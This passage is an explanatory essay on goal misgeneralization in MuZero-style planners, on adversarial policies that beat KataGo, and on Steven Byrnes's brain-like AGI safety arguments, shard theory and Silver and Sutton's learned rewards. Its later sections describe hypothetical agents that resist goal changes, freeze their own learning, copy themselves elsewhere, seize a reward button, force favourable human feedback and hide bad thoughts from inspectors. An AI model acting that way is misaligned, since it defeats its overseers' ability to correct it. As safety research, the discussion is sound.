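
To train the three functions, MuZero takes a stretch of recorded play and converts the observation at its start into a hidden state. It then applies the dynamics function five times, using the actions that the agent really took, and compares its predictions with the record:

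loss = Σₖ [ℓʳ(uₖ, rₖ) + ℓᵛ(zₖ, vₖ) + ℓᵖ(πₖ, pₖ)] + λ‖θ‖²

The sum runs from k = 0, before any imagined step, to k = 5. The ℓ terms measure how far the predicted reward r is from the observed reward u, the predicted value v from a value target z, and the predicted policy p from the search policy π.

In board games, the value target z is the final outcome. In Atari, MuZero adds the rewards of the next ten steps to the search's estimate of what follows, discounting by a factor of 0.997 per step. If those ten steps bring no reward, the target is 97% of the later estimate, so a wrong value may persist for a long time where rewards are rare. If the agent never finds a reward, it has nothing from which to form a goal. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards, MuZero's average score was 0, compared with 4,753 for a human player.

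MuZero's search chooses between plans by adding up each plan's predicted rewards and the predicted value at its end, so the model only has to get these sums right. The loss doesn't require the hidden state to reproduce the picture on the screen. If two mazes differ only in the colour of their walls, one hidden state can stand for both without affecting any choice. A model of this kind is *value-equivalent* to the real environment.

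For the same reason, MuZero's learned model could leave out the intended goal. If the coin is against the end wall in every training level, reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level always bring the same reward, so the loss does not favor representing them separately. The agent might then be unable to plan a route to a coin in the middle of a level, because its hidden states would not represent the coin. This prediction follows from the loss function, and no experiment has confirmed it.

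### A corridor with a coin and a wall

An invented example shows how search affects a failure like the one in CoinRun. An agent stands in a corridor with a coin three steps to its left and a wall three steps to its right. Reaching the coin earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. There are no other rewards and no discounting. In training the coin was always beside the wall, so the value output is 0.9 for the two cells nearest the wall and 0.1 for the others. The search compares walking straight left with walking straight right. It scores each plan by adding up the rewards along the path and, unless the episode has ended, the value of the last cell.

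| Illustration | Left, true rules | Right, true rules | Left, learned reward | Right, learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search of depth 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Search of depth 4 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |

With the true rules, an agent that searches two steps ahead goes right, because the search doesn't reach the coin and the choice depends on the value output. An agent that searches four steps ahead goes left, because the search reaches the coin and includes its real reward of 1. The search corrects the wrong value only when the coin is within its depth, so if the coin were 50 steps away, the agent would still walk to the wall. Leela's sacrifice puzzles are a real example of this kind of correction, since the tree search usually found the move that the network alone did not choose.

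The last two columns replace the true rules with a learned reward output that assigns reward to the wall instead of the coin. This could happen if the two had always been together in training. The deeper search finds a reward of 1 at the wall and none at the coin, so the agent goes right at every depth. Better predictions of movement would make it reach the wall more reliably, and *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* describes this danger. A MuZero agent whose reward output correctly assigned reward to the coin would behave like the agent with the true rules.

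In practice the policy output also matters, because it determines which plans the search examines. Suppose it gives stepping right a probability of 99% and stepping left 1%. If the average value of going right stays at 0.9, the selection formula first tries a step to the left after about 4,100 simulations. A search with 800 simulations would never find the coin, even with the true rules. (The calculation leaves out the noise that AlphaZero adds in training and the rescaling of values that MuZero uses in single-player games.)

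Langosco and colleagues note that a policy can misgeneralize even when its critic has learned the true value function. Search makes this less likely because it uses the value function to choose between moves, but a policy that heavily favors certain moves could still cause misgeneralization.

### The accuracy of MuZero's model

Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero's learned model did as well as a perfect model in Go, even in searches of ten seconds per move, a hundred times longer than those in training. In Atari, extra search brought smaller gains, which levelled off at around 100 simulations, and MuZero played well even when it chose actions from its policy alone. An Atari agent that relies so much on its policy resembles the CoinRun agent and could fail in the same way.

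In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues tested the learned model directly. They trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a simulated spacecraft and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. For a given sequence of actions, they compared the total reward the model predicted with the total the environment gave.

The predictions were almost exact over one or a few steps, but the errors grew with the number of steps, even for the agent's own policy. He and colleagues checked every sequence of eight actions in the pole task and of four in the other two, and found that the less probable a sequence was under the agent's policy, the worse the model predicted its rewards. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, a model saved early in training was also inaccurate for the better policies that the same agent learned later. Such a model cannot direct the search towards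 a better policy because it does not predict that the policy is better.

They then tested search in the learned model without the policy or value outputs, giving every action the same prior probability and estimating values by random play inside the model. This "free search" worked to some extent in the pole task, though far less well than with a perfect model, and failed completely in the spacecraft task and Breakout. When they let the policy guide the search again, search improved on the policy in the pole and spacecraft tasks but not in Breakout.

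He et al. conclude that the policy in MuZero saves time and also keeps the search among actions for which the model is accurate. In the pole task, they confirmed that the model's prediction errors were smaller when the policy guided the search than when it did not.

This is a sensible safeguard against a faulty model, but it may also preserve a proxy goal. If a coin is in an unfamiliar place, the agent has seldom taken the route to it, so the policy steers the search away from that route. If the search explores the route anyway, the model is likely to misjudge it. AlphaZero has only the first problem, because it searches using the game's actual rules, which are as accurate for unfamiliar moves as for familiar ones.

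The experiments measured prediction errors in the training environments and did not test goals. The tasks were small, and He and colleagues caution against applying the results to agents whose models learn from additional signals. They suggest that a model trained to reconstruct its observations might generalize better from little data. Such a model would have to retain some information about the coin to reconstruct it, but could still predict reward from the wall.

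### Beating KataGo

KataGo, a Go program that anyone can download, learns the same way as AlphaZero and plays far better than any human. In Go, two players take turns placing stones, and a player captures a connected group by occupying every empty point next to it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo.

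The adversary also used AlphaZero's method, but it played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself. During its search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started with random weights and first faced early, weak versions of KataGo, then later ones, and finally versions that searched more before each move.

The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early. The game ends when both players pass, and the adversary was then ahead under the computer rules KataGo trained on. Its training used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. It also worked when KataGo ran a few simulations. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

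They trained a new adversary against this protected version, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary led KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. Human amateurs can beat this adversary, but a Go expert on the team learned its strategy from the game records and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. The expert also won after giving KataGo a nine-stone head start.

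KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. Within months, the adversary won none of 50 games against a version that ran 32 simulations per move. But after more training against the improved KataGo, the adversary began to win again with a slightly different ring. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports the same pattern for later versions of KataGo, including one that came after the developer had added positions from two more attacks.

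| KataGo version | Simulations per move | Games won by the ring adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| Original | 1 million | 82% |
| Original | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023, after training on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023, after training on ring positions | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

The original KataGo faced one adversary, and each later version faced an adversary trained further to beat that version. The rates for 1 million and 10 million simulations come from 50 games each, and the 17.5% rate comes from 40. The defences made the attack harder but did not stop it. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (December 2025) still lists the attacks among the imperfections of AlphaZero-style agents. It also mentions that ELF OpenGo, another strong program, often misplayed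 ladders, a pattern that beginners learn.

### Did KataGo have the wrong goal?

Shah and colleagues require both retained skill and some non-trivial task on which the agent scores close to the best possible in the new situation. KataGo probably kept its skill, since it reached positions it rated as nearly certain wins, but such a task is hard to find. For example, KataGo did not give up the game to build rings or collect stones.

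KataGo's own predictions also suggest that it misjudged the position rather than pursued a different aim. It estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of a losing game, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the adversary captured the ring. Wang and colleagues compared the network's activations on a ring position and on one that differed by a single stone. The activations differed sharply in a few channels of the 26th layer, and later training against the attack changed these same channels. The failure seems to be one of capability, in that the network misread rings.

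Saying that KataGo's real goal was to reach positions with a high estimated value, and that it pursued this goal competently until the capture, does not separate a wrong goal from a wrong estimate. The same description would fit any mistake a planner makes about value. No simple goal predicts KataGo's blunders in the way that "reach the end of the level" predicts what the CoinRun agent will do in untested levels.

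Extra search lowered the adversary's win rate, as one would expect if KataGo had misjudged the position. But in the corridor, deeper search with the true rules also corrected a value output that had learned the wrong goal, so the effect of extra search does not show whether KataGo misjudged the position or learned the wrong goal.

KataGo's value output was badly wrong even though the reward was exact, the search applied the true rules, and training had used the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one graphics processor. Self-play had not supplied the hard cases needed to correct it. Wang and colleagues expect self-play to remove weaknesses that are easy to discover, but it missed one that a program tasked with finding weaknesses could exploit. The positions the developer added served the same purpose as distinguishing levels, and they corrected play against the attacks they came from better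 than against new variations. Similarly, if a value output learned a proxy that self-play never exposed, adding a fixed set of counterexamples might leave part of the proxy in place.

### Planning towards impossible targets

Some planners first choose a situation worth reaching, called a target, and then work out how to get there, instead of searching move by move. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* shows that when a learned network, the generator, proposes the targets, it can propose ones that the agent cannot reach. Most of these agents accept the proposals without checking them. The thesis calls the resulting behaviour delusional planning.

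It distinguishes targets that are permanently out of reach from those that are only temporarily so. If a robot has trained in many mazes with keys, its generator might propose "standing at the door with the key" in a maze that has no key, and the robot could never reach that target. If the maze did have a key but it was behind a closed gate, the target would be out of reach only until the gate opened.

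The proposed remedy is an evaluator that learns from pairs of situations whether the agent can get from one to the other. The agent drops targets that the evaluator rates as infeasible. The idea comes from a theory of delusions in people, in which one process forms beliefs and another rejects the false ones. According to the thesis, the evaluator significantly improved the performance of several kinds of planning agents.

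An evaluator that checks whether a target can be reached would not correct a reachable proxy goal, such as the wall in the corridor. Correcting it would require judging whether the target is worth reaching, which depends on the same reward and value outputs that learned the proxy.

### Why board games hide the problem

No one appears to have published a direct test of goal misgeneralization in MuZero or Dreamer. Dreamer is a family of agents that learn a world model and train their policy entirely on experience simulated by that model. *Objective Robustness* and its successors used agents without a built-in search. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021) studies how well MuZero generalizes, but a low score in new levels does not by itself show whether an agent lacks skill or is pursuing a proxy. The failure in the corridor with a learned reward therefore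 remains a prediction.

The successes of AlphaZero and MuZero in chess, shogi and Go provide little evidence about goal misgeneralization. In CoinRun, the coin was at the end of the level during training but elsewhere afterwards, whereas checkmate wins every chess game in which it occurs, both in training and later. Players with more pieces usually win, but some training games end differently, and those outcomes correct the agent's value estimates. The rules also determine the outcome exactly, so the designer doesn't have to devise a reward that might be wrong.

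The opponent can change after training, and the KataGo adversaries exploited this by leading the game into positions that self-play had rarely or never produced. The scoring rules and the meaning of a win stayed the same in those positions.

Changing the rules of chess without retraining the programs would show how much of the goal each one carries in its weights. Suppose the player who is checkmated now wins. An engineer could give AlphaZero's search the new rule, and the search would score every checkmate it reached correctly. The network's value output would still favour positions that used to win, so AlphaZero would probably play for the old goal until its search could reach the end of the game. MuZero gets the result of a checkmate from its network, so it would probably play for the old goal to the last move.

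## Brain-like designs in which a learned value function judges plans

MuZero scores a plan by adding the rewards it predicts along the way to its estimate of the value at the end. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, expects the most capable future agents to work more like the human brain. In his model, a learned value function judges a plan as a whole while the agent is considering it. The reward function corrects the value function after the agent has carried out the plan, but plays no part in choosing it.

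Byrnes calls the design a yet-to-be-invented variation on actor-critic reinforcement learning with a world model. Nobody has built such an agent, so he cannot test his predictions about its goals on a trained one. He bases them on neuroscience and on reasoning about the algorithm.

### Innate circuits and learned values

In *Two subsystems*, a post he revised in January 2026, Byrnes divides the brain according to which parts learn from scratch. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain and includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Like a network with random weights, it may have an elaborate structure but starts out knowing nothing. The rest is the Steering Subsystem, whose circuits evolution designed. Byrnes explains in *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* that the reward function is centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem, which are part of the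 Steering Subsystem. It treats pain as bad, for example, and eating when hungry as good. He argues that all human desires, including those for compassion and justice, come directly or indirectly from this reward function.

Two learning processes run throughout life. One builds the world model from sensory input, and the other adjusts the value function to match the reward. Byrnes illustrates the difference in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (August 2025). Hearing that the capital of Uganda is Kampala improves a person's world model without changing their desires, whereas trying a new activity and enjoying it creates a desire to do it again. In this account, a desire is a high value attached to an idea, which can be of something the person has never done, such as visiting Paris.

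The value function therefore responds to thoughts as well as to situations. In the comments on his essay *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes gives the example of someone who thinks of going to a candy store. The thought brings to mind eating candy, which has a high value because it has often come just before a reward. The whole plan then seems good, and the person sets off. The person doesn't need to predict future feelings or add up discounted rewards, and Byrnes doubts that brains compute such sums.

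### How value moves from a reward to its cue

Byrnes thinks the brain adjusts its values by temporal-difference (TD) learning or something similar. TD learning is the rule that spread value backwards from the charger in the robot's maze. Each update partly closes the gap r + γV(s′) − V(s), which is called the prediction error. It is positive when things turn out better than the old estimate and negative when worse.

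Suppose a mouse hears a tone, smells cheese a second later, and then eats the cheese for a reward of 1. Let α be 0.5 and γ be 1, with all values starting at 0. The tone comes at unpredictable times, so the value of the moment before it stays at 0.

| Trial | Error at the tone | Error at the smell | Error at the food | Value of the tone afterwards | Value of the smell afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
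| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.688 | 0.938 |
| After many trials | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

On the first trial, only the food is a surprise. On the second, the smell already has a value of 0.5, so its arrival raises the value of the tone. After many trials, the whole error occurs at the tone, and the food produces none because the mouse fully expects it. If the food then failed to appear, the error would be −1 and the value of the smell would drop to 0.5. Byrnes describes the same drop in value in a person with depression who puts on the jazz she has always liked, gets no pleasure from it, and probably won't try again.

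### How much of the model neuroscience supports

The evidence is strongest for the prediction error. In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys and found the pattern in the table. The neurons first responded to unexpected juice and later to the cue that predicted it, and their firing dipped when expected juice did not arrive. In 2013, Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues activated dopamine neurons in rats during a blocking experiment, and the rats learned about a second cue that they would normally have ignored. This is good evidence that the signal causes learning.

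TD learning cannot be the whole explanation, though. Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge taught rats that a lever signalled a squirt of unpleasantly salty water, and the rats learned to avoid the lever. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats crave salt for the first time in their lives. The rats went eagerly to the lever before tasting the salt in this state. The TD rule would have raised the lever's value only after a pleasant taste, so innate circuits must be able to change what an animal pursues without a new reward.

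There is also good evidence that the hypothalamus and brainstem contain innate circuits for hunger, thirst and pain. Support for dividing the whole brain into two subsystems is weaker. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls this division part of "a remarkable synthesis". Its author had proposed in 2016 that evolution built many specialized training signals into the brain, so this is an informed opinion rather than a test of the idea. Byrnes presents his account of decision-making as his own beliefs, not as a consensus.

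Byrnes's argument about safety depends most on the social part of the reward function, which is also the part with the least support. He has published a sketch of how it might work but writes that nobody knows how it actually works.

### Avoiding an addictive drug

Many people avoid a highly addictive drug because they do not want to become addicted. The drug would trigger a strong reward, but the thought of addiction has a low value, and the value function determines the choice. Some people with an alcohol problem take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and some people addicted to opioids take naltrexone, which blocks the opioids' effect. Byrnes describes this as editing one's own reward function to match the value function.

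Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent gives taking the drug a value of −3 and going home a value of 1, and that the drug would in fact bring a reward of 10. The agent goes home. The estimate of −3 is badly wrong as a prediction of reward, but TD learning cannot correct it because the agent never receives the 10. If the agent took the drug once, with α at 0.5, the estimate would become

−3 + 0.5 × [10 − (−3)] = 3.5

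and the agent would choose the drug at the next opportunity. The same agent could therefore avoid the drug for life or become addicted, depending on a single experience. A MuZero agent whose reward output correctly predicted the 10 would take the drug straight away, because its search adds predicted rewards to a plan's score.

An agent with a good enough world model could foresee how an experience would change its values and avoid the experience for that reason. Byrnes calls this "deliberate incomplete exploration", and his example is that he has never smoked because he doesn't want to get addicted. The agents that forgot the signal in the two-exit maze also stopped meeting the situations that would have corrected them, but only as a side effect of becoming skilled. Adding random actions in training might not help much, because an agent with this foresight could also avoid places where a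 random action would expose it to the experience.

This could help or harm the designer, depending on what the agent already values. It could protect an intended goal from a faulty reward function, or a proxy goal from a correct one. An agent with access to its own code could protect its current values more directly by lowering its learning rate or building a successor that does not update its values.

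Byrnes expects most capable agents to resist changes to their goals, because a change usually makes the present goals harder to achieve. In his example, a man several years into a nuclear disarmament project refuses a drug or a meditation workshop that would leave him content with the world as it is, because the project would then fail. But Byrnes does not think resistance is inevitable. People often welcome changes in their desires as they grow older, and an agent might likewise have other desires that lead it to accept or even seek some changes.

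### When the error corrects itself

The CoinRun agent's weights were fixed when the experimenters moved the coin. An agent that kept learning would reach the end wall, receive no reward, and give the wall a lower value next time. Byrnes therefore thinks goal misgeneralization usually corrects itself in agents that never stop learning. In his model, the remaining failures involve plans that the agent deliberately avoids trying and plans that it cannot undo. Any correction would come too late if the agent had already copied itself to another computer or rewritten its reward function. *What Values May an AI Learn?* (January 2026), an introduction by another author, uses the term "distributional leap" for the shift from training to a setting where an AI could take over.

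The tree-chopping agent that cut down its last tree is a small, measured example of the irreversible case. Nobody appears to have shown an agent trained from scratch avoiding an experience to protect its values. Such an agent would have to predict its own future learning, which none of the small agents was known to do.

Byrnes also uses his model to predict when an agent would pursue the reward signal itself. Suppose the reward function returns 1 whenever someone presses a large red button on the wall. The agent will probably come to value the button being pressed, and may take control of the button. It won't necessarily break open the wall and short-circuit the wire behind the button, even if it understands the wiring, because it evaluates that plan using its current value function, which assigns a high value to the button and none to the wire. If it did short the wire once, the reward would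 change its values, much as a first dose of a drug might.

In the comments, a reader objected that this was too delicate, because the designer would have to give the agent exactly the right level of understanding. A simple agent might be satisfied by a video of the button, and a slightly more intelligent one might turn its attention to the wire. Byrnes replied that an agent that keeps learning would find the video unrewarding, and that understanding how a drug works does not make anyone addicted to it. The reader saw people's refusal of cocaine as evidence that reinforcement learning during a lifetime cannot fully explain human motives, and thought evolution must have built in a concern for the real world.

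The drug example does not settle this disagreement. In Byrnes's model, the low value a person assigns to addiction must itself come from innate drives, such as those that make pain and other people's disapproval unpleasant. Values learned from some rewards could be overriding another reward that the person has never received, so the example does not show that a person can acquire a goal with no basis in reward.

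### Correcting the value function too little or too much

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes uses "sculpting" for the process by which reward reshapes the value function. The longer it continues, the more closely the agent's values match the reward function, including any mistakes in it. Over-sculpting therefore leads to specification gaming. If the reward includes human feedback, for example, the agent may learn that it can force people to give good feedback. Under-sculpting leads to goal misgeneralization, because the agent keeps values that the reward function would have changed.

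Byrnes thinks a single cut-off, after which the value function stops updating, is too crude a way to prevent over-sculpting, although the agent might remain very capable because its world model could keep learning. Stopping early helps against ordinary overfitting because a network tends to learn the simple, general pattern before the noise, but an intended goal may not be the simpler one. He compares "don't be misleading" with "don't get caught being misleading". Both require a model of what the other person believes, but the second is more directly connected to the moment when that person becomes annoyed. An agent would probably learn the second one first, in which case no stopping time would produce the intended goal.

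A more selective method is to find a concept such as "human flourishing" inside the trained agent, give it a very high value by hand, and prevent later updates from outweighing it. Byrnes proposed such a plan in 2023 but has since become more pessimistic about it, because concepts change as an agent learns. When people consider whether a strange future counts as flourishing, they keep checking how they feel about it, and those feelings come from their innate drives. An agent that has only the concept has no such feelings to check, so it might extend the concept in a way that people would find obviously wrong.

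If the agent stops the updates itself, the result depends on what it values at that moment. Byrnes expects those values to vary with the order of its experiences and perhaps even with the random seed. The maze agents trained on two goals support his point about order, since swapping the training stages could change which object they preferred. He considers this dependence a smaller problem than changing concepts, though it makes the agent's goals harder to predict.

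A commenter pointed out that the two terms wrongly suggest a safe middle ground, since an agent can match the reward function too closely in familiar situations and still have uncorrected values in unfamiliar ones. Byrnes does not claim to have a solution.

### Rewards that depend on what the agent is thinking

Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviourist" if it depends only on the agent's outward actions and the state of the world. The grounded rewards that Silver and Sutton propose appear to fit this definition, and he argues that agents could exploit any of them. His general concern is that an agent breaks a small rule during training, goes unnoticed, and gains reward. TD learning then raises the value of breaking rules unnoticed. When undetected cheating increases reward, an agent that never cheats gets less reward than one that only avoids getting caught. Correct judgement by the designer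 doesn't prevent this, because the reward function can penalize only detected violations.

To show that people differ, Byrnes imagines a supernatural being that offers him a button each day. On the first day, pressing it would put a speck of dust in the eye of a distant alien and prevent 100,000 people from contracting HIV, so he presses it. By the tenth day, it would destroy a planet of peaceful aliens in exchange for a small bubble tea for his spouse. He refuses, even though nobody would find out. Merely thinking about the aliens' suffering triggers a negative reward, which he says is as real and immediate as that of stubbing a toe.

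A reward of this kind is "non-behaviourist", because it depends on what the agent is thinking. Byrnes suggests the following mechanism:

1. Innate circuits in the brainstem respond to signs of another person, such as a face, a voice or certain kinds of touch.
2. While those signs are present, a learned predictor is trained to recognize the thoughts that accompany them.
3. When nobody is there, the predictor stops learning but still responds to thoughts about people, and so can trigger compassion for someone far away.

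The third step is a selective form of under-sculpting. Without it, people might learn from every unnoticed betrayal that it is acceptable to harm a friend who is absent. The same arrangement can also preserve mistakes. If just thinking of a spider causes alarm, the alarm can confirm itself and may persist through thousands of encounters with harmless spiders.

This mechanism is a hypothesis, and it could not explain all good behaviour. One reader guessed that at least 1 to 5% of people would keep pressing Omega's button, and argued that dependence on others and the risk of punishment do much to restrain everyone else. Byrnes agreed. He uses human kindness as proof that a learning agent can be kind, without claiming that most people would stay kind with unlimited power.

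Byrnes thinks that some non-behaviourist reward is necessary to make an agent trained by reinforcement safe, but not sufficient. Curiosity is also non-behaviourist, because it depends on the agent's thoughts, and he expects it to make misalignment worse. A review of his earlier post *My AGI Threat Model* raises the same problem, that designers might add curiosity to make an agent more capable and so move the reward further from what they want. An agent might also learn to avoid the thoughts that bring a penalty, and Byrnes mentions compassion fatigue, in which people shut others out because feeling for them has become too hard.

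### An agent without social drives

Suppose an agent sees people queuing and learns that they receive ice cream after a few minutes and that nobody objects to their being there. It now knows how to get ice cream, but it will join the queue only if it already values ice cream or something else that queuing brings. Most people also have some desire to do what others do, especially those they admire, and Byrnes attributes this to their innate reward function.

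The same applies to learning about people's feelings. Hunters and soldiers can model the minds of those they intend to kill. An agent without social drives could therefore understand people very well and still treat them only as means to its own ends. If cooperation served those ends in 95% of situations, the agent would cooperate in those and not in the other 5%. Byrnes compares such an agent to a human sociopath and regards this as the default outcome when the reward function lacks social drives.

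Byrnes extends the argument in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), published in February 2026. An AI that could found innovative companies or invent new fields of science must have some way to find the right actions, because choosing at random would not work. He thinks only two ways work in practice. The AI can search for actions that bring about the future it values, which he calls consequentialism, or it can imitate skilled humans.

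A consequentialist search selects plans by their results, whatever means they use. If the agent values a person's happiness, the best-scoring plan may be to drug the person by force. Byrnes cites the many cases of specification gaming, in which agents exploit faulty rewards, as evidence that reinforcement learning and planning algorithms behave this way unless programmers find a way to prevent it. Most of those cases took place in games and simulations with no people to harm, so they are indirect evidence about how a general agent would treat people.

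### Why text-trained models may mislead

Language models usually treat their users well, which seems to count against Byrnes's prediction. He accepts this as some evidence about language models but thinks it is weak evidence about from-scratch agents, because pretraining turns observations directly into behaviour. When the next letter in a human text is "a", the model learns to produce an "a". An agent that watches a person speak learns to predict sounds, but these predictions do not specify how to move its own mouth. People do imitate one another, but in his view only when they want to. Someone may try skateboarding after an admired friend takes it up, but may be put off if a despised acquaintance does.

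On this account, language models are kind largely because they imitate people who are mostly kind. Byrnes wrote in February 2026 that the models' abilities also came almost entirely from imitation. He expects either that the models will never get far beyond human knowledge, or that developers will add enough consequentialist training to dilute what they learned from people. Commenters objected that reinforcement learning already made up a growing share of training. One thought it more than 50% likely that continued training in good character would keep such models kind as they learned. This might work for a system first trained on human text, but an agent trained from scratch would have no such character to maintain.

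Byrnes also said he would "DEFINITELY feel confused" if a company trained a model by reinforcement learning from random weights, without pretraining, and it did not turn out psychopathic. That result would count against his view. Existing from-scratch agents such as AlphaZero and the Sokoban network cannot provide this test, because they have no representation of people whom they could treat well or badly.

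### Shard theory's reading of human values

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022, begins with a similar picture of the brain but reaches a more hopeful conclusion. According to the theory, reward strengthens whatever computations led up to it. When a small child drinks juice, the sugar triggers a reward that strengthens the child's tendency to reach for juice when it is in view. This tendency is a "shard", a learned influence on decisions that is active in situations like those in which it formed. Adults have many shards, including some for friends and for honesty, and choose plans according to the shards' combined influence.

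None of these shards needs to represent reward. A person who values friends will reject a plan that replaces them with a pleasant drug, because the shards used to judge the plan are about friends. If this is right, the reward function doesn't need to be safe for an agent to maximize, as long as it produces good values early, before the agent can protect the values it has.

Byrnes also expects agents to value the things that have tended to precede reward, as in the button example, but he doubts that early values last in an agent that explores well. AlphaZero may learn early that losing its queen is bad, yet it still finds positions where sacrificing the queen wins. Humans have likewise invented ice cream, video games and virtual friends, all of which strongly trigger innate rewards and would have seemed very unlikely 100,000 years ago.

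The small agents offer some support to each side. The maze network that pursued cheese or the corner depending on context behaved much as shard theory would predict. The agents trained on two goals in a row kept values from the first stage, but pursuing the old goal usually did not reduce their reward in the second. That experiment therefore hardly tested the cases that concern Byrnes, in which abandoning an early value brings more reward. None of these agents had the foresight to protect its values, and both his argument and the hopes based on shard theory depend on such foresight.

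### Could kindness come from somewhere else?

One commenter on the February 2026 post questioned the step from planning to ruthlessness. A planner maximizes an internal evaluation of the situations it imagines, so its goals depend on which learned concepts it values highly. These could include obedience or keeping promises. A long search might find plans that only seem obedient because of errors in the world model or value function. But such errors would also make the agent fail at ordinary tasks, so developers would need more robust planning methods anyway, and those methods might protect social goals too.

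This is a good reply to the claim that planning alone makes an agent ruthless, but it does not explain how the value function would learn to rate obedience highly. If it had learned to rate appearing obedient highly instead, better planning would not fix it. An agent can predict the results of its actions perfectly and still value the wrong one, as in the example of the corridor with the coin and the wall.

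Another commenter suggested that selection could favour real kindness. Someone who only pretended to care about friends would have to keep track of both the truth and the pretence, and friends are good at noticing pretence. Most people did not evolve to be sociopaths, and developers can observe an AI much more closely than people observe one another. Byrnes answered that lying is tiring mainly for people who dislike it. He thinks that if developers inspected an AI's thoughts and trained it not to have bad ones, it would learn to hide them. He also pointed out that evolution selected the human reward function itself, whereas programmers normally write an agent's reward function by hand. This leaves open whether a deliberate search over reward functions could find one that produces kindness.

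A reader of the August 2025 post argued that much of human morality comes from culture and reasoning. For example, people lived alongside slaves for most of history and felt little concern, and later arguments changed what many of their descendants feel. Byrnes replied that people absorb culture because their innate drives make them want to. If so, a from-scratch agent without those drives would learn human morality as a fact about how people behave.

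Another reader proposed raising an AI as parents raise a child. Byrnes agrees that the training environment matters but thinks no environment can make up for a bad enough reward function. He points to identical twins, who have similar personalities even when they grow up with different families in the same country. This is good evidence that genes matter within an ordinary range of upbringings, but it does not show that genes act through a reward function. Byrnes accepts that a twin who grew up in a very different society would probably have quite different goals.

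In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes treats innate human social and moral drives as a possible starting point for designing an agent, though he says the question of what code would produce good motives is unsolved. He cannot rule out that kindness also depends on growing up with a human body, in a human community, at human speed, so even an accurate copy of those drives might not be enough.

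## Lifelong learning from rewards in the world

Designers normally fix an agent's reward function before training, so any mistake in it lasts as long as training does. Silver and Sutton propose a reward function that people can keep correcting as long as the agent runs. Their essay, an April 2025 preprint of a chapter for the MIT Press book *Designing an Intelligence*, describes agents that would learn from experience for years. A second network would compute their reward from measurements of the world. The CoinRun failure could then happen in either the agent or its reward function, because training would shape both.

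### From a request to a reward

A language model's weights usually stay fixed while people use it. Silver and Sutton want agents to keep learning from a single stream of actions and observations that continues for months or years. A health agent connected to a user's wearable devices could then recommend something that brings no benefit this week but improves their health over a year.

The agent would learn from grounded rewards, which come from the effects of its actions, rather than from prejudgements, which are ratings an expert gives before anyone sees those effects. If the agent suggests a cake recipe, a user's report of how the cake tasted is a grounded reward, while an expert's score from reading the recipe is a prejudgement. Silver and Sutton argue that an agent trained on prejudgements cannot discover strategies that its raters undervalue.

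No single measurement covers everything users want. The proposal therefore includes a reward network, which takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs one number. If the user's request is "improve my fitness", the network might combine heart rate, sleep duration and steps taken. If the user wants to learn Spanish, it might return exam results. The user also reports how satisfied they are, and training uses these reports to adjust the network.

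Silver and Sutton call this bi-level optimization and describe it in words. With θ (theta) for the agent's weights and φ (phi) for those of the reward network, the two levels are roughly:

- **Low level:** choose θ to maximize the return computed from the reward r_φ.
- **Top level:** choose φ to maximize the satisfaction of the user whose agent is trained on r_φ.

The numbers in this example of a correction are invented. A change of 1 in any signal means the full improvement the user hopes for. The network first gives heart rate a weight of 0.5, sleep 0.2 and steps 0.3.

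| Plan the agent could recommend | Heart rate | Sleep | Steps | Reward at first | Reward after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long walks early and late | 0.2 | −0.4 | 1.0 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Short walks, regular bedtime | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Cycling, regular bedtime | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.26 | 0.42 |

The agent recommends long walks, which have the highest reward. The user walks more but sleeps less, and after two weeks reports being exhausted. The top level then raises the weight on sleep to 0.4 and cuts the weight on steps to 0.1. Long walks now have the lowest reward of the three plans, and no engineer had to notice the problem or rewrite any code.

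### Old values under a new reward

The feedback in the example changes the reward function, but the agent's value estimates change only as it receives new rewards. Suppose the agent has learned to value each plan at its first reward, always recommends the plan with the highest value, and after each recommendation moves that plan's value halfway to the reward received. It recommends long walks again and receives 0.04, so their value falls from 0.32 to 0.18. Short walks now have the highest value, 0.29, so the agent recommends them next. It receives 0.33, and their value rises to 0.31.

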